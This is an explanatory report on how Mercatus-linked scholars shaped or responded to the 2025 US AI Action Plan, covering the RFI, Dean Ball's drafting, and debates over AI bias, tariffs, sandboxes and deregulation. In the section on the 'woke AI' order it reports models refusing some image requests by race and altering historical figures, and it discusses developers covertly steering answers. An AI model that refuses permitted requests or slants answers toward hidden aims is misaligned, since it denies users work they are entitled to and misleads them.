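# Mercatus Center scholars and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

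## The White House request for comments and who answered it

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. The policy document makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects including regulation, data centres and export controls. Before writing it, officials asked the public what it should contain and received more than 10,000 responses. Scholars linked to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, both responded to the request and worked on the plan. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a former Mercatus research fellow, submitted his advice from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Dean Ball left Mercatus for the White House, where he drafted the plan.

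### The order and the request

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and the national security adviser 180 days to submit a plan for achieving this. He had revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on his first day back in office. The three officials also had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it.

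The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small office that controls no agency's budget, led the writing of the plan. On 6 February it put out a request for information (RFI), a government notice inviting public comments. The National Science Foundation published the formal notice, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), on OSTP's behalf, with a deadline of 15 March.

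OSTP asked for "the highest priority policy actions" and did not limit the topics. Its suggestions included chips, energy, open-source development, cybersecurity, regulation, intellectual property, export controls and government procurement, whose conditions bind only those who sell to the government. Each person or institution could send one response of up to 15 pages, which had to state that the government might reuse its contents "without attribution". That condition makes it harder to trace the plan's ideas. A passage that matches a comment may have come from that comment, from another that made the same point, or from no comment at all, and officials have no duty to say which.

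The White House made no enforceable promise to commenters. The notice ends with an assurance that comments "will be taken into consideration". Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, went a bit further in the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), where she looked forward to "incorporating the public's comments and innovative ideas".

A comment on a proposed regulation has more legal weight than a comment on an RFI. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed binding rule, take and consider comments, and explain its decision. A judge can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. Officials may ignore a comment on an RFI, and the commenter has no comparable claim against them. Trump's order also has a clause denying that it creates any right enforceable in court.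 In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball explained that the resulting plan is not legally binding either. An executive order uses the word "shall" and commands federal employees, whereas the president did not sign the plan.

The office of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, collected the comments. Its archive page, *Comments Received in Response to*, holds the 10,068 responses that remained after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. When OSTP published the collection in April, the White House said the comment period had lasted seven weeks, but it was a little over five by the dates in the notice.

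Just Security, a law and policy journal, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable and several Washington research centres among the respondents. Ball remembered responses from Hollywood actors, former politicians and a great many private citizens.

### The Mercatus Center and its comments

Mercatus dates from 1980 and describes its work as market-oriented research. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott 2026) is a good example of how its scholars think about regulation. In it, Alden Abbott, a Mercatus senior research fellow and former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, advised the two federal antitrust agencies on when rival firms may work together on AI. A regulator can mistakenly permit a harmful arrangement or scare firms away from a useful one. Abbott thinks the second mistake is unusually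 harmful in a young technology, because the lost products and standards may never appear. Vague rules make that mistake more likely, since a firm unsure of the law will drop a project with uncertain profits even if the public would have gained a lot from it. Abbott asked the agencies for safe harbours, which are published descriptions of conduct they will ordinarily leave alone. He would keep the existing prohibitions on fixing prices and dividing up customers.

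Ball took a similar position in his work at the centre. In his paper on deepfakes, he recommends holding people liable for spreading malicious AI content and avoiding unenforceable mandates, according to the summary on the Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* page. Adam Thierer, who spent twelve years at Mercatus, calls this general approach "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may build and experiment unless what they do raises tangible risks or harms. The approach relies on harms appearing early and clearly enough for the law to deal with them afterwards, which those who want stricter AI rules doubt will happen.

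Abbott's filing is one of what Mercatus calls its "public interest comments". The first page carries a notice that the ideas in it "do not represent official positions" of the centre or the university, and the scholar signs under his own name. A comment on Mercatus letterhead is therefore one scholar's view and should not be reported as a Mercatus recommendation. Chilson and Smith (2025), who answered the RFI from the Abundance Institute, another free-market group, also wrote that the views were theirs and not necessarily their employer's. By contrast, the R Street Institute, where Thierer now works, filed in its own name.

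### Who wrote from where

Searches of Mercatus's website and the government's archive, using several wordings, found no filing on the RFI by anyone then at the centre, though they may have missed one among the 10,068 documents.

Two other filings are easy to mistake for a Mercatus response to the February RFI. *Request for Information—Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (Stratmann 2025) is a Mercatus public interest comment addressed to OSTP, but it answers a later request, about regulations that hinder AI. Thomas Stratmann, an economist at George Mason University and a senior research fellow at Mercatus, submitted it on 27 October 2025, three months after the plan came out, and wrote about tribal governments. The other filing answers the February RFI and comes from George Mason, but it is not a Mercatus document. The AI-in Gov Council, a partnership led by the university's chief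 AI officer, Amarda Shehu, and an executive of the technology company Brillient, wrote it about the government's use of AI.

People who had once worked at Mercatus answered the request from other organizations. Thierer wrote R Street's comment. In *What You Should Be Reading*, a reading list from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, McGarry (2025) named it one of the three best comments, along with those of the Abundance Institute and NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The Abundance Institute's suggestions included regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes or waives some rules for a limited time so that a firm can test a product under supervision, and preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Both ideas have support among free-market scholars generally, which is another reason not to credit them to a particular centre without documentary evidence.

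The Mercatus Center's *Matt Mittelsteadt* page describes Mittelsteadt as a former research fellow in its AI and Progress programme, where he worked on cybersecurity, the supply of AI talent and the design of AI regulation. The Cato Institute's *Matt Mittelsteadt* page places his time at Mercatus before his time at Cato. Neither biography gives the date he moved, but Cato's news release *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025) is dated 20 February, two weeks after the RFI opened. His comment is in a file dated 13 March, three weeks after the release.

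*Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information* (Mittelsteadt 2025) is a four-page document on Cato letterhead. Mittelsteadt wrote that his comments did not represent the views of any party or special interest group. He argued against the new tariffs and against government efforts to combat ideological bias in AI, meaning a political slant in a model's answers, though people disagree about what counts as slant. He may well have formed these opinions at Mercatus, but he filed the comments as a Cato scholar. He has since left Cato as well.

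### Dean Ball and the writing of the plan

Ball was at Mercatus for the whole comment period. His Mercatus page lists a single public interest comment, on draft government guidelines about the misuse of powerful AI models, and nothing on the Action Plan. He had given his advice earlier and more informally. A week or two after the November 2024 election, he published an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, on what the new administration should do about AI. People on their way into government read it and got in touch. He was soon talking to Michael Kratsios, whom Trump had chosen to run OSTP, and Kratsios asked whether he would consider joining the government too.

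The paperwork for Ball's move to OSTP took months. Congress keeps OSTP's budget small, so many of its staff formally belong to another agency, a university or a nonprofit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's biography, *Dean Woodley Ball*, also mentions a post as strategic advisor at the National Science Foundation, which may be how OSTP brought him on despite its small budget. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he learned it was his last day at Mercatus on the day itself, said a hurried goodbye, and started in government the following Monday. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates his arrival to mid-April 2025.

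The plan names as its authors Kratsios, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. Trump had assigned the job to the holders of those three posts in January. Ball's biography calls him the "primary staff drafter". In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving, he said he personally "held the pen" for most of the process. By his account this gave him real power, because when two agencies wanted opposite changes, the drafter decided between them. Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from Ball, speaking to friendly interviewers, and he had some reason to emphasize his role. But he also said he was not the sole author, and his accounts agree with one another.

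Ball arrived in mid-April and said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) that a first draft was complete by the end of April or early May. He told Statecraft that the late-April text was about 75 per cent similar to the published one. OSTP had been working under the assignment since January, so he may have had earlier work to build on. But he also said that he had done most of his research for the plan before he joined the White House, and he advised anyone taking such a job to work out their ideas beforehand, since there would be no time to develop them there.

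Much of the plan's thinking seems to date from Ball's years as an outside scholar, so his work is a likelier channel from Mercatus to the White House than any comment. The link is still loose, because he had done the work he brought to OSTP in several places. Besides his Mercatus post, Ball had his own newsletter, a fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation and a tie to Fathom, another AI policy organisation.

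Getting agreement took the remaining two and a half months. Normally the White House convenes every agency with a stake in a policy and lets each comment on the whole text. Ball thought this would produce unhelpful objections and leaks, and would kill some of the better ideas. He instead sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which he estimated led to 20 to 40 small parallel reviews. White House offices saw the whole text about a month before release. The agencies saw it at the very end and had to approve only their own parts. Ball also used AI models to simulate the agencies' objections in advance so that he would have answers ready. He told Frazier and colleagues that everything he had cared deeply about and pushed for got into the plan.

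On release day, in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*, Ball called the public's input, which came to 10,068 comments, "essential". He later said that he had read many of the comments himself and that their value varied widely. A small number were extremely useful, including some specific proposals about power for data centres, from which he learned the subject. Groups representing dairy farmers raised matters he would never have thought of, but he did not find enough firm ideas to write a section on agriculture. He said OSTP turned down other proposals he considered great, to keep the plan short and focused.

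Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), itself a respondent, judged that the plan "reflects and incorporates" many of the respondents' recommendations. A match between a comment and the plan does not show that one caused the other, particularly when the drafter had done most of his reading beforehand. CSET also noted a large gap between the comments and the plan. Many respondents, including Google, had stressed that the United States needs immigration to keep its lead in AI talent, but the plan does not mention immigration, and under an RFI officials did not have to explain the omission.

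Trump presented the plan at a summit in Washington on 23 July, one day after the 180 days ran out. The same day, he signed three executive orders on AI, covering permits for data centres, the export of American AI, and the political slant of models that the government buys. Unlike the plan, those orders bind federal agencies. Ball announced his departure on 11 August, after four months, and returned to the Foundation for American Innovation. He was expecting his first child and did not think he would be especially good at getting agencies to carry out the plan.

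## Mittelsteadt's case against bias rules and tariffs, and what the government did

In his March 2025 comment, Mittelsteadt asked the administration to leave ideological bias in AI models to the market and to rethink its tariffs. Four months later, Trump made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to the government, and the Action Plan proposed no change to the tariffs.

### The argument about bias

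At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised that American AI systems would be "free from ideological bias". Mittelsteadt answered that no developer can deliver this. A language model builds its answers from probabilities learned from a huge amount of text, so its output varies, and nobody can feasibly check everything it might produce. He noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, warns users in its terms of service to expect some offensive or inaccurate answers. He thought that if the leading developers struggle to control their own models, federal officials would struggle more.

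That is a good argument against a rule that demands no bias at all. It is weaker against a rule about intent, since a developer who cannot guarantee balanced answers can still refrain from ordering the model to slant them. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have since made a version of the argument that also covers intent. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) describes post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, often by collecting people's preferences among its answers. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, so every finished model contains deliberate judgements and there is no neutral original to return to. Some cases are still easy to judge, such as an instruction to change the race of historical figures. But the groups' point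 is hard to answer when arguments about political slant concern emphasis and framing, as many do.

Mittelsteadt also warned that bias rules would slow the industry. Developers would have to test more, add safeguards and keep monitoring compliance, he argued, and American firms would fall behind foreign ones. He gave examples of how fast the market moved without such rules. OpenAI's o1 introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and within months xAI and Anthropic had released their own. OpenAI took six weeks to match Google's Deep Research tool. These examples don't show how much a bias rule would delay firms, which depends on what the rule requires.

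Mittelsteadt preferred to rely on competition. Anthropic had drawn on the UN's declaration of human rights to guide its models, while xAI advertised "Reasoning from First Principles", which he considered a more conservative approach. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, add to the choice, and users can compare answers to detect a slant. Comparing answers protects people who suspect a slant and make the effort, but someone who asks a single chatbot a factual question may do neither. The government could help that person by making developers disclose the instructions they give their models, without dictating answers, but Mittelsteadt did not discuss disclosure.

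Mittelsteadt wanted officials only to oppose bias that governments impose. He hoped a clear federal position would influence the states, other countries and perhaps future administrations. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, gave similar advice in its own comment. It asked that the plan not define "ideological", because any definition would be political.

### The plan and the "woke AI" order

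The government accepted part of this. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, says that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI. It also recommends that the Commerce Department examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, which fits Mittelsteadt's advice to oppose government-imposed bias.

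But the AI Action Plan rejected Mittelsteadt's main request. It recommended that the government contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Mittelsteadt had not written about the framework, and his principle could be used to argue for or against the deletions, since they could either remove a government opinion from a technical guide or replace it with another.

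Trump turned the procurement recommendation into an order on the day the plan came out. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he argued that Americans will depend on AI to learn and get information, and that social agendas in models make the answers less accurate. He called DEI one of the most destructive of these agendas and gave three examples. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it did so for other races. A third had told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump was blunter in remarks quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

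The model that altered historical figures appears to be Google's Gemini. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after public ridicule, without a government order. The episode supports both Trump's claim that developers sometimes introduce such distortions and Mittelsteadt's claim that the market can punish them for it.

Trump set two conditions for language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build partisan judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor may satisfy the second condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Trump did not offer this option for truth-seeking,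 but he told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, to allow for technical limitations. A vendor that breaches the conditions and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to remove the model.

Mittelsteadt responded the same day in a statement from the Cato Institute. He praised the plan's emphasis on innovation, including its review of existing federal rules, and its support for open-source developers, AI diplomacy and cyber defence. He called the use of procurement to shape models' ideology the "biggest error". He said that objectivity is hard to define and that technical efforts to contain perceived bias had yet to work. If the government's effort did work, he argued, American companies would lose foreign customers who did not want models shaped by another government's whims. He did not mention tariffs.

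### Regulating compared with buying

A regulation on AI outputs would bind every developer it covered, but a company can avoid a procurement condition by not selling to the government. Mittelsteadt warned against federal efforts in general in March without making this distinction, and some of his arguments are weaker when the government is acting as a buyer rather than a regulator.

Mittelsteadt's argument that customers should pick models that suit their values also helps the other side, because a federal agency is a customer too. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who oppose federal control of AI speech, concede that Trump's order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

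The argument about delay depends on how companies respond. A developer could make a separate version for agencies and leave its public model unchanged. If one version for everybody is cheaper, the government's preferences will also reach private users. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its conditions can affect how companies develop products. Mittelsteadt's warning about foreign customers assumes that the government's preferences will reach models sold outside the government.

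Mittelsteadt's point about probability applies to any contract that demands neutral results, because a supplier cannot guarantee them any more than a regulated firm can. His objection to government-imposed bias also applies, because Trump's order lists critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas he considers a problem and lists none from the political right. Vendors can infer that a left-leaning slant is more likely to lose them a contract.

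### What vendors have to provide

OMB's guidance was due by 20 November 2025 and came out three weeks late. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, restated the neutrality principle without the order's reference to DEI. He told agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
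- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the product
- user guides or similar resources
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Many developers already publish most of this. An agency may ask for more, including the system prompt and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of matching questions about opposing political positions. Vought set no minimum score for models. He gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and told them to amend existing contracts where practicable. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It does not cover national security systems. Agencies need not apply it to free open-source models but should check them before use.

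So far the guidance requires much less testing than Mittelsteadt feared. It may also do little to make models neutral. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Agencies have begun to apply it. In a May letter, *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the Department of Energy told its contracting staff to put the two principles into new solicitations and orders for language models. Vendors may face more work because the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed a separate clause on protecting federal data in language models. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) expect it to impose "substantial obligations". The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition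 for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

Trump had written in his order that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. On 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued the guidance, Trump signed another order that leaned toward such regulation. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, to explain how that law applies to AI models and to state laws that require changes to their "truthful outputs".

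The FTC announced a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC reasons that AI companies advertise their products as useful and accurate, so customers reasonably expect the best answer the system can give. A company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving its customers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the draft concerns steering towards undisclosed objectives, which makes it less vulnerable to Mittelsteadt's point that all models err. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* adds that the FTC emphasises disclosure over prohibition, and that a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue.

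The commissioners also criticised Colorado's AI law, saying it appears to coerce companies into altering output to serve the state's ideological goals. They argued that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

Several free-market groups agreed with the FTC about Colorado but opposed the draft. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, distinguished ideology that a government requires from ideology that a developer chooses, much as Mittelsteadt had. They think the FTC repeated Colorado's mistake, because officials checking whether a company had described its model honestly would have to compare the description with the model's answers and decide how ideological those answers were.

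Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, supported this with history. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. They also cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not correct what they see as a slant in private speech. They accepted that the FTC can act on specific claims that evidence can disprove. In 1967, for example, it ruled against a publisher that advertised that a book would enable readers to prevent most diseases. A promise to be "useful and reliable" is much harder to test than that claim.

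In the Cato Institute's *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) asked how officials would distinguish a political agenda from a mistake. They also revived Mittelsteadt's argument about speed, arguing that any update might disappoint some users and expose the company to a claim of deception. Their example was Anthropic's Fable 5. After the administration blocked the model over security concerns, Anthropic re-released it with filters that send some dangerous questions to weaker models. The example is not very convincing, because a safety filter is not obviously an ideological goal, and a company can avoid the charge of secrecy by announcing the filter.

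Consumer groups objected for different reasons. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center denies that correcting discrimination makes a system less accurate. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the whole statement, which it considers an attempt to claim powers Congress never granted.

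Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data about what consumers expect. They would prefer rules that make companies publish existing facts, such as the system prompt. Such a rule would give users the information that Mittelsteadt's market solution needs, without making companies describe their own answers as ideological, which the FTC's disclosure might require. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the public until 31 July to comment. Searches turned up no final version.

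### Tariffs on chips, steel and transformers

Mittelsteadt's other request concerned the cost of building AI. Companies had pledged to invest more than $1 trillion over four years, and he argued that tariffs would reduce what that money could buy. He thought tariffs on some materials could only raise prices, because no American producer could replace the imports. He wrote that the United States has not produced tantalum, which Nvidia's AI chips need, since 1959, because the country's reserves are low grade. He blamed the Clean Air Act for the end of American gallium arsenide production in 1985. The AI Action Plan recommended reducing regulation under that act to speed up construction.

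Mittelsteadt cited a 2023 study by the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, which found that the 2018–19 tariffs on Chinese goods raised semiconductor prices by 3 to 4 per cent. Trump was now threatening a 25 per cent tariff on foreign chips generally. Buyers can avoid a tariff on one country by switching to suppliers in another, so a general tariff could raise prices by more. His other figure, a $32 billion burden on the technology sector, comes from a 2022 report for the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group with an interest in lower tariffs. The report covers consumer products, so it is a poor guide to the cost of AI hardware.

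He expected steel tariffs to hurt data centres too. Citing the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, he put the facility that houses the servers at 23 per cent of construction costs, and steel is its main material. But 23 per cent is the share of the whole facility. As an illustration, suppose that steel makes up a fifth of the facility's cost and that a 25 per cent tariff raises the price of all of it by the full amount:

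0.23 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0115

Total construction costs would rise by about 1.2 per cent, assuming steel accounts for one-fifth of them. Even if steel accounted for the entire cost, the increase would be only 5.75 per cent. Steel tariffs alone seem unlikely to stop many projects.

Mittelsteadt worried more about transformers, because data centres cannot receive power without them. Buyers were waiting 120 to 210 weeks for one, according to a 2024 report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that domestic factories met only 20 per cent of demand. Mittelsteadt feared that Canada, Mexico and China, which he said supplied most of America's transformers, might respond to tariffs by restricting exports. China had already restricted exports of some minerals, and Canada had threatened to limit exports of oil, minerals and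 electricity.

His source for those three countries' share does not quite support the claim. The source is a World Bank trade table for "Parts of Electrical Transformers", a category that also includes parts for static converters, which change one form of current into another. The table does not measure trade in finished transformers, which the three countries may well dominate.

Supporters of tariffs can use the same shortage to argue for more American factories, but a tariff raises prices at once and a new factory takes years to build. The plan does not discuss this trade-off. It calls for bringing chip manufacturing back to create jobs and protect supplies from foreign rivals, and for using American products in the country's AI infrastructure. Its policy chapters, as AGORA reproduces them, mention tariffs once, as a way to penalise allies that undercut American export controls. The chapter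 on the electric grid does not mention transformers.

Trump raised the steel tariff for most countries from 25 to 50 per cent seven weeks before the plan came out. At the higher rate, the increase in the example above would be about 2.3 per cent. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those imported for American data centres. The exemption spares AI developers much of the cost that Mittelsteadt had called the most direct threat to them, although nothing connects it to his comment. Trump has changed his tariffs often, so importers may be paying different rates in late 2026.

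## Removing rules, sandboxes and government use of AI

Mercatus scholars agreed with the White House more on regulation than Mittelsteadt did on bias or tariffs. No Mercatus filing on the plan is known, so the best guide to their views is what they published while they worked there. The fullest statement is *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt 2024), a brief for federal leaders that Mittelsteadt produced with Dean Ball nine months before the plan came out. He based it on four principles: build agencies that can adapt quickly, look for engineering solutions before writing rules, concentrate on spreading the use of AI, and regulate conduct rather than models. *State AI Policy Principles* (Ball 2025) repeated all four for state officials in April 2025, the month Ball joined the White House.

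Ball could have brought these ideas into the plan himself, but other free-market groups had already asked OSTP for much the same things in their filings.

### Rules that hinder AI

Mittelsteadt was more interested in finding out what the rules were than in repealing them. Many laws written without AI in mind already cover it, and nobody had a complete list. He wanted agencies to review their statutes and publish how each one applies to AI. His model was a Federal Communications Commission ruling that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. OMB or another agency would then compile a map of who regulates what. Congress could use it to find gaps, overlaps and contradictions, and companies could look up the rules for their products.

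If an old law fit AI poorly, the agency would propose a change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had done this for medical devices. It normally approves a device once, but software that learns keeps changing, so the FDA proposed a process that allows updates.

An earlier attempt at such a review had failed. In 2020 Trump ordered agencies to identify their powers over AI, but only 12 per cent complied. Mittelsteadt blamed the order's timing, a few weeks before a change of president, and the fact that nobody was responsible for carrying it out. He suggested putting OMB or another agency in charge.

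In the plan, which AGORA reproduces, the White House told OMB to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules, guidance and agreements that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. OSTP would ask businesses and the public for examples. Officials are looking only for burdens, so this review is narrower than Mittelsteadt's, which could also have found a gap that needed a new law.

The R Street Institute had asked for something closer to the plan's version. Quoting another think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, it called for a comprehensive review of existing regulations. Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*, wanted each agency head to explain in writing how the agency would speed up AI development. The plan's review can't be traced to either filing.

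On 26 September, OSTP (2025) asked the public for examples of rules, guidance, forms and administrative processes that hinder AI, and allowed a month for responses. Stratmann, at Mercatus, responded with proposals that agencies could adopt without new legislation. Federal programmes often send money and approvals through the states, which leaves tribal governments waiting on state paperwork. He wanted agencies to treat tribes as they treat states unless a statute clearly provides otherwise.

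Two of Stratmann's proposals would speed up federal reviews. Agencies need OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before they collect information from the public, and Stratmann asked for a fast track for small tribal AI pilots that use data stripped of identifying details. He also asked for a quicker route through FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services for the federal government. Tribes would hold their own encryption keys and could inspect records of who had used their data, so officials would not need rigid rules about where to store it.

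Stratmann proposed trying all this with 14 tribes and publishing the results every quarter, including measures such as how many days people wait for a clinic appointment. He named a responsible agency and a measure of success for each reform, which would make it easy to see if one had failed. Some of his proposals add rules, such as having agencies publish model licences for cultural knowledge that a tribe wants to restrict. The filing is useful on its subject but too specialised to represent a general Mercatus position on AI regulation.

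The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked OSTP to withdraw the request. EPIC (2025) objected that OSTP had asked only how rules hold AI back, and so ignored severe harms that AI already causes. The objection also applies to the plan, where the White House had set the question. Companies can describe how a rule burdens them, but an official deciding whether to repeal it also needs to know what harm it prevents. People who benefit from a rule may not know it exists.

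The White House also recommended reviewing FTC investigations begun under Biden and the agency's past orders and settlements. The FTC would try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the plan as a reason.

This recommendation fits poorly with the free-market case for few new rules, which depends on enforcing the old ones. Mittelsteadt wanted agencies to enforce existing laws more strongly. R Street cited the law against unfair and deceptive practices, which the FTC enforces, as one reason AI needs no new regulatory system. Both could still defend the Rytr decision, because the FTC had acted against the maker of a tool rather than the people who posted fake reviews. Chilson and Smith had asked the FTC to make that distinction. But the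 plan's test is whether an order burdens innovation, and even an order against a company that deceived its customers could fail that test.

### How a sandbox works

One of Mittelsteadt's arguments supports sandboxes, though he did not include them among the 11 policy options in his brief. He wrote that people discover a technology's limits and dangers by using it widely, and that laboratory tests cannot prove a model free of risk. A sandbox allows some of that use before regulators decide whether the ordinary rules suit the product.

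Chilson and Smith made the detailed proposal. They asked for a single sandbox covering several federal agencies, similar in purpose to one in Utah. Suppose a company has software that can renew routine prescriptions, but a rule requires a doctor to approve each renewal. Under a scheme like theirs, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The company applies to the sandbox office, identifies the rule that stands in its way and explains how it will protect patients.
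2. The office checks the company against its entry criteria and brings in the agencies whose rules apply.
3. The company and the agencies sign an agreement that relaxes the rule for a limited time and sets conditions, such as a maximum number of patients.
4. The company offers the product while the office monitors it, and the office can remove a company that breaks the conditions.
5. When the agreement ends, the ordinary rule applies again, and the office advises the agencies or Congress on whether to change it permanently.

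The sandbox office would also keep template agreements, so that companies would not each have to negotiate from scratch, and could offer participants access to some federal data. Chilson and Smith also wanted it to act as a "pro-innovation advocate" to the agencies. That combination is questionable because the office would be supervising the same companies it was advocating for.

The public benefits mainly from the advice at the end. Without it, a sandbox is an exemption for selected companies, whose competitors still have to obey the rule. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau ran two programmes called sandboxes and a third that issued letters promising not to take action. It mostly used them to approve or reassure individual companies, and made little use of what it learned to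 improve its rules. It ended two of the three programmes in 2022, under Biden, and announced in early 2025 that it would accept applications again.

The plan's two-sentence recommendation on sandboxes calls for "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence" where researchers and companies can test AI tools quickly, with help from regulators such as the FDA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Participants would have to share their data and results openly, a condition that Chilson and Smith had not proposed. Open sharing would help other companies and the public learn from each test, but might deter firms with trade secrets.

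The White House left most of the sandbox design unspecified, including which rules an agency could relax, who would choose the participants, how long a test could last and who would compensate someone the product injured. A "center of excellence" need not relax any rules. Agencies cannot waive a statutory requirement unless the statute lets them, so an ambitious sandbox would probably need legislation.

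Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would let companies apply through OSTP for two-year waivers of federal regulations and renew them for up to ten years in total. Ten years is long for a test, and a waiver of that length would more or less repeal the rule for the company that held it. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, places the bill in a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. It had not become law when Kraus wrote in January 2026.

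States can set up sandboxes for their own rules without waiting for Congress, as Utah did under a 2024 law. *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball now works, argued that America's technical lead matters only to the extent that AI is put to use. It said AI agents can build whole software projects unaided because software is lightly regulated. That can't be the full explanation, since a computer can also check code cheaply and automatically, which it can't do for a medical treatment. Utah can relax only its own rules, so it could not relax the prescription rule in the example if that rule came from the FDA.

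### Government use of AI

The Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, a December 2023 comment by Mittelsteadt, responded to draft OMB guidance on how agencies should use AI. It predates the plan by a year and a half and concerns another administration's policy. Mittelsteadt thought officials were focusing too much on the risks of using AI and too little on the harm of not using it. For example, if an agency insists on human translators because it trusts them more, many people who need a translation will not get one in time. He accepted that ordinary software is sometimes better than AI, but he thought heavy procedures would stop agencies from comparing the two.

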